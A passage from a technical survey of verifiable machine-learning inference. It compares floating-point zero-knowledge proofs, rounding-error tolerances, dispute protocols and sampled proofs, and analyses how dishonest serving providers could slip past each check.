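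The polynomial must also belong to the interval that contains x. The paper's constraints enforce the choice of interval and the choice of polynomial separately, but none requires the two to match. An implementation has to add that constraint, because without it a dishonest prover could evaluate the polynomial of a different interval.

### What follows IEEE 754 in ZIP

Riasi and colleagues describe ZIP as compliant with IEEE 754. An honest provider's computation does comply, but the proof does not enforce full compliance.

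| Part of the network | What the proof enforces |
|---|---|
| Linear layers, exact version | Every 64-bit addition and multiplication follows IEEE 754 |
| Linear layers of LeNet-5, faster version | Random combinations of the outputs are right within a small tolerance |
| ELU and SeLU | The output is within 0.09% of the polynomial |
| Exponential and inverse square root | The output is within 0.9% of the polynomial |
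| GeLU | The output is within 9% of the polynomial |

These tolerances are far larger than the rounding error of a 64-bit number, which is about one part in 10¹⁶. Even bf16 rounds to within 0.4%, so the proof allows an error in GeLU more than 20 times as large as bf16 rounding would. The correct value of GeLU at 1 is 0.841, and if the polynomial is accurate there, the proof allows any value from about 0.77 to 0.92.

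Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest provider can deviate within δ, but argue that the bound prevents arbitrary results. They don't calculate how much the final output could change if the provider deviated in every activation. Their definition of soundness requires the exact output of the model, but the check guarantees only that each activation is close to its polynomial. The soundness theorem therefore holds only if "correct" includes every output that such deviations can produce.

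The high precision therefore mainly benefits honest providers, who can serve an accurate model and still prove its replies. A 16-bit integer proof without such tolerances gives the client a stronger guarantee, though about a slightly different model.

### Proving times and model sizes

With this method, a GeLU takes 5,830 constraints, about 1,170 times fewer than the exact circuit, or about 4,600 when a proof contains many GeLUs. Proving one GeLU takes 240 milliseconds. Riasi and colleagues quote 0.38 and 0.025 milliseconds for two earlier fixed-point methods, which makes them roughly 600 and 10,000 times as fast.

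They tested complete proofs on two networks, using a server with 48 processor cores. One was LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s, which they ran on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the faster version of the linear layers, the proof took 14 to 21 minutes, depending on the activation function, and checking it took nearly six minutes. The proof took 40 to 47 minutes with exact additions.

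The larger network, mini-BERT, has four transformer layers and vectors of 256 numbers. It classifies sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 collection as positive or negative. Its proof took 37 hours to generate and 51 minutes to check. The linear layers took 34.5 of the 37 hours, so eliminating all the time spent on the non-linear functions would have shortened the work by only 7%.

The next table sets these proofs beside integer proofs of larger models.

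| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 14–21 min |
| ZIP | mini-BERT | 11 million | 37 h |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 124 million | 104 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 32.5 billion | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion | 59 s |

Sable and FlashProve ran on GPUs, so their times aren't directly comparable with ZIP's. DeepProve is a fairer comparison because Yoon and colleagues ran it on 32 processor threads. It proved a model with 11 times as many parameters in less than a thousandth of the time ZIP took. Text length may explain part of the difference, but Riasi and colleagues don't say how many tokens their sentences had.

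They expect that spreading the work over many machines and using specialized hardware could cut proving time to seconds, but integer provers can use the same methods.

### Did the small networks need 64 bits?

Riasi and colleagues justify the additional work by pointing to the accuracy lost in fixed-point arithmetic. On SST-2, mini-BERT classified 85.65% of the sentences correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 77.14% in fixed point. They also tested a network with about 250,000 parameters on estimating people's ages from UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces. The average error was 6.2 years in 64-bit arithmetic. Replacing the activation function with its polynomial increased the error by 2% to 5%, and the fixed-point version did not converge.

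These losses are much larger than those of the integer language models, even with Sable's 8-bit arithmetic. Riasi and colleagues don't report how many bits their fixed-point version used or how they chose its scales. Their results show that a poor conversion can ruin a network, but not that a good one would.

Neural networks also rarely need 64-bit numbers. Large language models typically run in bf16, so a proof about 64-bit arithmetic would apply to a more precise model than the one customers use. ZIP's method would work with other formats, but changing the format wouldn't remove the partial sums that take up most of the proving time.

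### Approximate constraints

A system from July 2026 avoids much of this work by building the approximation into the proof system itself. In ordinary R1CS, every equation must hold exactly. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues (2026), in *Spain*, use rational numbers and let each equation be wrong by up to a small ε. A division z = x/y then takes a single constraint,

|y · z − x| ≤ ε,

with no remainder and no range check. The error in z can be as large as ε/|y|, so the designer has to know how small y can become.

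Comparisons also become simple. To show that x is at least y, the prover supplies a number t for which t² is within ε of x − y. If x − y is clearly negative, no such rational t exists. A finite field would allow forgeries, because many negative numbers have square roots modulo p. In Spain, the verifier chooses the prime at random only after the prover has committed to t, so the prover can't prepare a square root that exists only modulo that prime.

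The verifier checks all constraints together. The prover reports the sum of their squared errors and uses a version of sumcheck to prove that the sum is correct. If the sum is at most ε², no single error can exceed ε. An honest prover has to keep its errors smaller than ε, because the squares of many small errors can add up to more than ε². With m constraints, an error of at most ε/√m in each always keeps the sum within ε².

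On GPT-2 with 32 input tokens, Spain needs 42 million constraints, and the proof takes 750 seconds on one processor core. DeStefano and colleagues estimate that with the constraint counts of Ernstberger and colleagues' circuits, the same proof would need 22.6 billion constraints and take 45 hours. For two tokens, they estimate 37 hours. The small difference between 37 and 45 hours suggests that these estimates don't include a separately rounded addition for every term of every dot product, so a proof that checked each rounding would take even longer.

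The integer system zkGPT, which was built for GPT-2, proved the same 32-token computation on the same machine in 64 seconds. Spain took 12 times as long and doesn't hide the weights, but it is more general and also handles fluid simulations and optimization problems.

Spain also doesn't prove what a GPU computed. In their machine-learning tests, DeStefano and colleagues allowed each operation an error of up to 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the prover met this limit by running the model in 128-bit floating-point arithmetic. A bf16 number near 1 can be off by up to 2⁻⁸, so the values from an ordinary server wouldn't satisfy the constraints. The provider would have to run the model again at higher precision, so an honest reply could lack a proof, as with an integer model.

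The tolerance could instead apply to a whole sum, so the prover needn't account for the rounding of each partial sum. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano et al., 2025) generalizes sumcheck to prove that a large sum approximately equals a stated value.

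## Allowing a rounding error and checking a sample

A prover doesn't have to prove every rounding step in a long sum if the verifier accepts any result close enough to the exact one. The prover can also save work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation. Both changes weaken what the proof establishes, because some wrong results can pass.

### A rounding bound for a dot product

Suppose a server multiplies the numbers x₁, …, xₙ by y₁, …, yₙ and adds the products. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floating-point numbers and 2⁻⁸ for bf16. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one in its own multiplication and up to n − 1 in the additions. Each rounding changes it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The total error is therefore at most

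γₙ · Σᵢ |xᵢ||yᵢ|, with γₙ = nu / (1 − nu).

For n = 4,096 and 32-bit sums, nu is 2⁻¹² and γₙ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The bound holds for any order of additions, so it covers every result that an honest GPU might give at different batch sizes. A prover can establish the exact sum with sumcheck and then prove one inequality per output. But the formula requires nu to be less than 1, so if a GPU kept its running sums in bf16, the bound would apply to at most 255 terms.

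The real error is usually much smaller, because the bound assumes that all roundings push the result in the same direction, when they partly cancel. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) also uses a probabilistic bound of about 4u√n, which holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if rounding errors behave like independent random numbers. For 4,096 terms it is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 16 times smaller than the worst-case bound. The formula also assumes one long chain of additions, but a GPU computes many partial sums in parallel, so each product goes through fewer roundings. Song allows for n/16 + 64 roundings, which is 320 for 4,096 terms.

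The absolute values in the formula loosen the bound further. If each of the 4,096 products is 1 or −1 at random, the absolute values add up to 4,096, but the result is typically around 64. A GPU can add these numbers in 32-bit arithmetic without error, yet the bound permits an error of 1. A tolerance set as a fixed percentage of the result would be too strict, because when positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result can be smaller than the rounding error of an honest computation.

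### One operation at a time

In a network, each result is an input to later operations, which can magnify its error. A worst-case bound has to assume that they always do, so after a few operations it is too large to be useful. Song calculated this bound for the output of a complete layer. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median bound was 7.2 × 10⁸⁷ times the change that the layer makes to its input, so a check that used it would accept practically any output.

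Both systems therefore check each operation separately. The server records the inputs it used, which contain the rounding errors of earlier operations. The check compares the recorded output with the exact result for those inputs, so the tolerance only has to cover the rounding in one operation. This requires a longer record, and Song's design stores about seven times as many values as a check of whole layers would need.

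Small errors at every step can still add up to a large one at the end. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cites a construction by Or Zamir of networks that compute the same function as an ordinary network but let small deviations at each layer steer the final result. Local checks therefore don't guarantee a correct reply for every possible network. For ordinary networks, the evidence about how well these checks work comes from attempts to exploit the tolerance.

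### Disputes instead of proofs

Yao and colleagues first described TAO in October 2025. It relies on the threat of a check, and usually nobody produces a proof.

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights and the list of operations, along with an error limit for each operation.
2. The provider runs the model and posts a hash that covers the input and the output. If nobody objects before a deadline, the result stands.
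3. A challenger who reruns the model and gets a result that differs too much can open a dispute. The provider divides the computation into parts, and the challenger names the first part whose output is outside the limits. They divide that part again, and continue until a single operation remains.
4. If the provider's output for this operation violates the theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses a deposit. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on it, using tighter limits.

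To set the tighter limits, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recorded how much the results of each operation differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For Qwen3-8B, most of the measured differences were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while most of the theoretical bounds were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻².

They then simulated a provider that knows the whole model and adjusts the output of every operation, within the limits, to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They divided the possible wrong answers into five groups by how far each was behind the right one. The table gives the highest success rate among the five groups.

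| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 2.4% |
| Three times the measured differences | 0% | 0% |

The measured limits also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. But the attack was a poor test of near-ties, because the simulated provider aimed for a random token from each group, and with a vocabulary of about 150,000, this was hardly ever the second most likely one. Even when the limits equalled the measured differences, failed attacks on Qwen3-8B narrowed the gap between the target token's score and the most likely token's by about 0.8 on average. If the second most likely token responds similarly, a provider could often get it chosen when the most likely token is less than about twice as probable.

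A dispute takes little computation. When the parties divide the model in two each round, they need 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger's total computation equals 0.39 to 1.24 runs of the model. The software settings that TAO requires increased the latency of Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic, but large models usually run in bf16.

TAO is not zero-knowledge, because the challenger needs the weights and the input. The challenger also needs hardware comparable to the provider's. TAO's security depends on how often results are checked. If 5% are checked, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating in order to deter it. A client who receives an unchallenged result has no proof that it is correct, since it may never have been checked.

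### Proving a random sample

If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the verifier picks k pieces at random, the chance of missing every wrong piece is

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

Unlike the polynomial test in a full proof, a plain sample finds an error only if it includes a wrong piece of the work. If half the work is wrong, 20 samples miss every error with a probability of about one in a million, but if only 1% is wrong, 105 samples still miss every error 35% of the time.

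The prover must commit to all its intermediate values before it learns which pieces the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could compute only those pieces correctly and invent the rest.

A provider that commits first can still cheat if a hash of the commitment determines the sample, as it does in proofs that need no interaction. The provider can make up some values, compute the hash and see which pieces it selects. If the sample includes a false piece, the provider changes a value slightly and tries again until the sample misses every false piece. Cryptographers call this grinding. Lim and Yong tested it on GPT-2 with two false pieces among 25. With a sample of ten pieces, the provider needed three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

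One defence is to take so many samples that grinding is hopeless. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of a service. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the probability that any of them succeeds is at most

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

Lower values of σ need more samples. The same security takes 205 samples for σ = 0.3 and 691 for σ = 0.1.

Alternatively, an auditor can record the commitment and only then supply a random number that determines the sample. Lim and Yong point out that the auditor must accept only one commitment per request. The auditor also needs a rule for providers that refuse to answer after seeing the sample, because they could otherwise refuse and try again to get a new sample.

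### Sampled proofs of Llama-2-70B

Lim and Yong apply sampling to integer models, using a modified version of DeepProve. They divide Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces, and the prover commits to the values that pass between them. The prover always proves the first and last pieces, which connect the computation to the prompt and the reply, and three others chosen at random from the remaining 161.

Committing and proving took 1,259 seconds on a server without GPUs, and verification took 46 seconds. If one of the 161 pieces is false, the sample includes it with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. If the same piece is false each time, finding it with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits.

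The test was also limited to eight tokens, and computing the model's integer version took 13.5 hours because that program used a single processor thread. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Lim and Yong also didn't measure how closely the integer version of Llama-2-70B follows the original. Token agreement was about 85% for the much smaller TinyLlama.

They used TinyLlama to compare different sample sizes on the same computation, which has 47 pieces. The times include the commitments.

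| Random pieces proved | Time | Proof size | Chance of finding one false piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 0.07 MiB | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| All 45 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Proving five random pieces of each reply is an inefficient way to find a single false piece. It takes 277 seconds per reply and finds the false piece 11.1% of the time. If the provider instead proved one reply in nine completely, with the auditor choosing which, a false reply would be found just as often, but the proofs would take only about 140 seconds per reply on average. Sampling pieces works much better when the cheating affects much of the computation. If 22 of the 45 pieces were false, five samples would find at least one of them 97% of the time, while complete proofs of one reply in nine would still catch only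 11.1% of false replies.

Lim and Yong also proved twelve short requests together in 181.9 seconds, whereas separate proofs would have taken about 1,188 seconds. Most of their prover's work depends on the weights, which the requests share. But the requests also share one random sample, so the auditor gets one chance to catch the provider instead of twelve.

### Following one path through the network

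In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the verifier recomputes the sampled parts itself instead of checking a proof of them. The provider commits to the activations with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output neuron, and the provider reveals its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it and the corresponding weights. The verifier recomputes the neuron's value from those inputs and weights, then picks one of the neurons that feed into it at random and repeats the check there, until it reaches the input of the network.

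They first tried checking isolated neurons, but this often failed to detect a substituted model. In their experiments, discrepancies usually appeared only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would pass. A path from the output to the input goes through every layer, including the late ones.

Making a commitment and revealing a few values takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. The guarantee is weaker, but the verifier can still detect a provider using a model that behaves substantially differently from the one it claims to use. Experiments with ResNet-18 image classifiers and Llama-2-7B supported this. Several attempted forgeries also failed, including one that used gradient descent to search for activations that would pass the check.

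These experiments don't rule out forgeries that are harder to detect. Each path includes one neuron per layer, so if a provider falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096 and computes everything after it correctly from the false value, a random path has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the falsified neuron. The protocol also reveals weights and activations, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

### FlashProve-Next

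Song, an independent researcher, combines rounding bounds with sampling in a prototype called FlashProve-Next, which is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve. It is meant for companies that serve closed models in bf16 or FP8. The proof hides the weights, the system prompt and any reasoning that the company doesn't show to the user.

1. The provider commits to the weights in the format it actually uses, and to the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. The commitment includes an error contract, which gives a rounding bound for each kind of operation on the provider's hardware.
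2. While the model runs, additional code records the inputs of every matrix product and attention step, along with the values that pass between layers.
3. After the reply, the prover commits to this record. A hash of the commitment and the reply selects the samples.
4. For each sampled block of computation, the proof calculates a reference result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output lies within the permitted error.

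A provider could declare loose bounds to allow itself more error, so a public limit applies to every contract. For a matrix product, the permitted error depends on the absolute values of the weights, and the provider also commits to those values.

The contracts allow a small fixed error as well as one proportional to the exact result, because a proportional bound alone would in rare cases reject an honest computation. Song gives an example in which attention assigns a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁴·⁵ to each of 1,024 tokens. This is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the GPU rounds it to zero. If the values of these tokens are as large as 2⁶⁰, the exact result is about 2⁻⁸¹, but the GPU returns zero.

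### Honest servers and cheating servers

Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks from five models, including an FP8 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, which uses a 4-bit floating-point format for its experts. In an earlier test on two small bf16 models, the largest error in an honest computation was 99.4% of the limit, so the limits could hardly be tighter without causing false rejections.

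TAO's theoretical bounds, by contrast, were hundreds of times too large. The number format probably explains most of the difference. Storing a result in bf16 can change it by up to 0.4%, and honest servers regularly come close to that limit. TAO's outputs are 32-bit numbers, so storing them causes almost no error, and the loose bound for the additions determines the tolerance.

Song also simulated cheating servers with Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows how much of the computation, weighted by its cost, was outside the permitted error.

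| Cheat | Blocks checked on their own | Including earlier blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 82% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 68% | 100% |
| 8-bit floating-point weights (simulated) | 68% | 100% |
| Skipping every second layer | 23% | 97% |
| Skipping every second layer and recording zeros | 0.01% | 99% |

The last cheat saves 38% of the computation but almost escapes the first kind of check. Any matrix multiplied by a vector of zeros gives zeros, so if the server records zeros for a skipped layer, the layer's matrix products are all correct. Song therefore counts a block as wrong if any block it depends on is wrong, going back up to three attention or feed-forward steps. This catches the cheat, but the proof takes about ten times as much work.

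Checking whole layers would have been much weaker, since with the 8-bit weights it found errors in only 3.3% of the computation. When Song checked individual matrix products, the errors in the wrong blocks were typically 55 to 312 times the permitted size.

### How much cheating the thresholds permit

FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the choice of each generated token. Its guarantee applies only when at least half of one pool is wrong. Song writes that a provider could therefore pass while getting just under half of the computation wrong, or replacing just under half of the tokens, in every reply.

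The proved statement permits this, but such a provider would almost certainly fail the check. Every sampled piece has to be correct, so if 49% of a pool is wrong, the chance of passing is 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁰². The check is much weaker against small changes. Replacing one token in a 500-token reply may be enough to change a recommendation or a number, and a provider that did this would pass about 81% of the time and could use grinding if the first attempt failed.

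A threshold of 10% would require 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. It still wouldn't reliably detect a single changed token. Song accepts this limitation because the system is meant to stop providers from saving computation, and replacing one token saves almost none.

Some cheats do save computation, and Song deliberately excludes them. A provider could set the internal vectors for most of a long prompt to zero after the first few layers. In a model with 80 layers, this could save 92% of the work on that part of the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. At that rate, about one attempt in 73 would pass all 105 samples. Song considers the cheat too exotic to be worth preventing and hasn't measured how much it would damage the replies.

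A server could also skip work on long texts. Attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight, so the server could ignore many of them and stay within the permitted error. In tests on Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens, a server that knew the attention weights in advance could have saved 52% to 55% of the computation. Recording one more number per token and attention head reduced the saving to between 33% and 37%. Real servers don't know these weights in advance, so they would save less.

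### Proving times and unfinished parts

Song has proved complete replies from two small models, using an older and a newer version of the proof system.

| Model and version | Samples | GPU | Total time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, older | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

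The older version took about 1,009 times as long as generating the reply, and the newer one took about 103 times as long. The comparison is rough because the GPU and the number of samples also changed. The newer version needs only 153 samples because an outside party supplies the random number, and its target failure probability is 2⁻²⁰ instead of 2⁻⁴⁰. The run with Qwen3-4B shows that the software can handle a larger model, but it offers little security because it samples only two tokens. If half the tokens were wrong, both samples would miss the errors one time in four.

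These proofs take longer than FlashProve's, which took 59 seconds for a model with several hundred times as many parameters. Each sample takes a long time to prove because the proof has to calculate the permitted error and hide which part of the network it checks. The number of samples doesn't grow with the model, so the method should compare better with full proofs at larger sizes, but nobody has shown this yet. For the FP8 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only some matrix products. That proof took 1.5 seconds, but it uses public weights and doesn't connect the computation to the reply.

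A provider would also have to make some changes to its server, although Song calls the serving process unmodified. The server must keep long sums and the final token scores in 32-bit precision, which reduced throughput by 1% to 3% in tests with Qwen3-0.6B. Song's sampling rule reduced throughput by another 4% to 7%. In separate tests with Qwen3-4B, recording the intermediate values reduced throughput by 1% to 13%, with the largest loss for long prompts and many simultaneous requests.

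Several parts of the security argument are incomplete. The proof of zero knowledge covers only the older version. Song verified many of the mathematical steps in Lean, but the formal theorems assume that the polynomial commitments are secure and that the program's circuits match their formal description. The run with 315 samples followed dependencies back one step instead of the three the design calls for. There are no rounding bounds yet for linear attention, which some recent models use. The system also can't fully hide what kind of architecture a model has.

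### Exact floating-point proofs for training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed verifying training by sampling, without any rounding tolerance, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A developer would publish hashes of intermediate values throughout the run. An auditor would later pick a training step, and the developer would rerun it and prove that randomly chosen bf16 and 32-bit operations give exactly the committed values. Devices on the network between the computers would provide independent evidence that the training took place. The GPUs would have to produce the same bits every time, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated overhead is 2% to 10% of the training cost, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built the system. The paper lists 13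 open problems and estimates that a working prototype would take about three years.

### Checks that need weights or trust

Verifiers who hold the weights or are willing to trust another party can use methods that take less computation, and Song's survey gives figures for several. With TOPLOC, the server sends a 258-byte fingerprint of its activations for every 32 tokens, and the verifier compares it with its own run of the model. DiFR compares the server's tokens or activations with a rerun and detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Both require the verifier to have the weights and the full text, and DiFR also needs the random seed to compare sampled tokens. Verde uses kernels that give identical results on different machines, so several operators can run the same model and settle any disagreement. The client doesn't need the weights but must trust that at least one operator is honest,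 and the kernels slow 32-bit inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. With trusted hardware, the client needs neither the weights nor a second run but must trust the chip's manufacturer. Using it on an H100 reduces throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.
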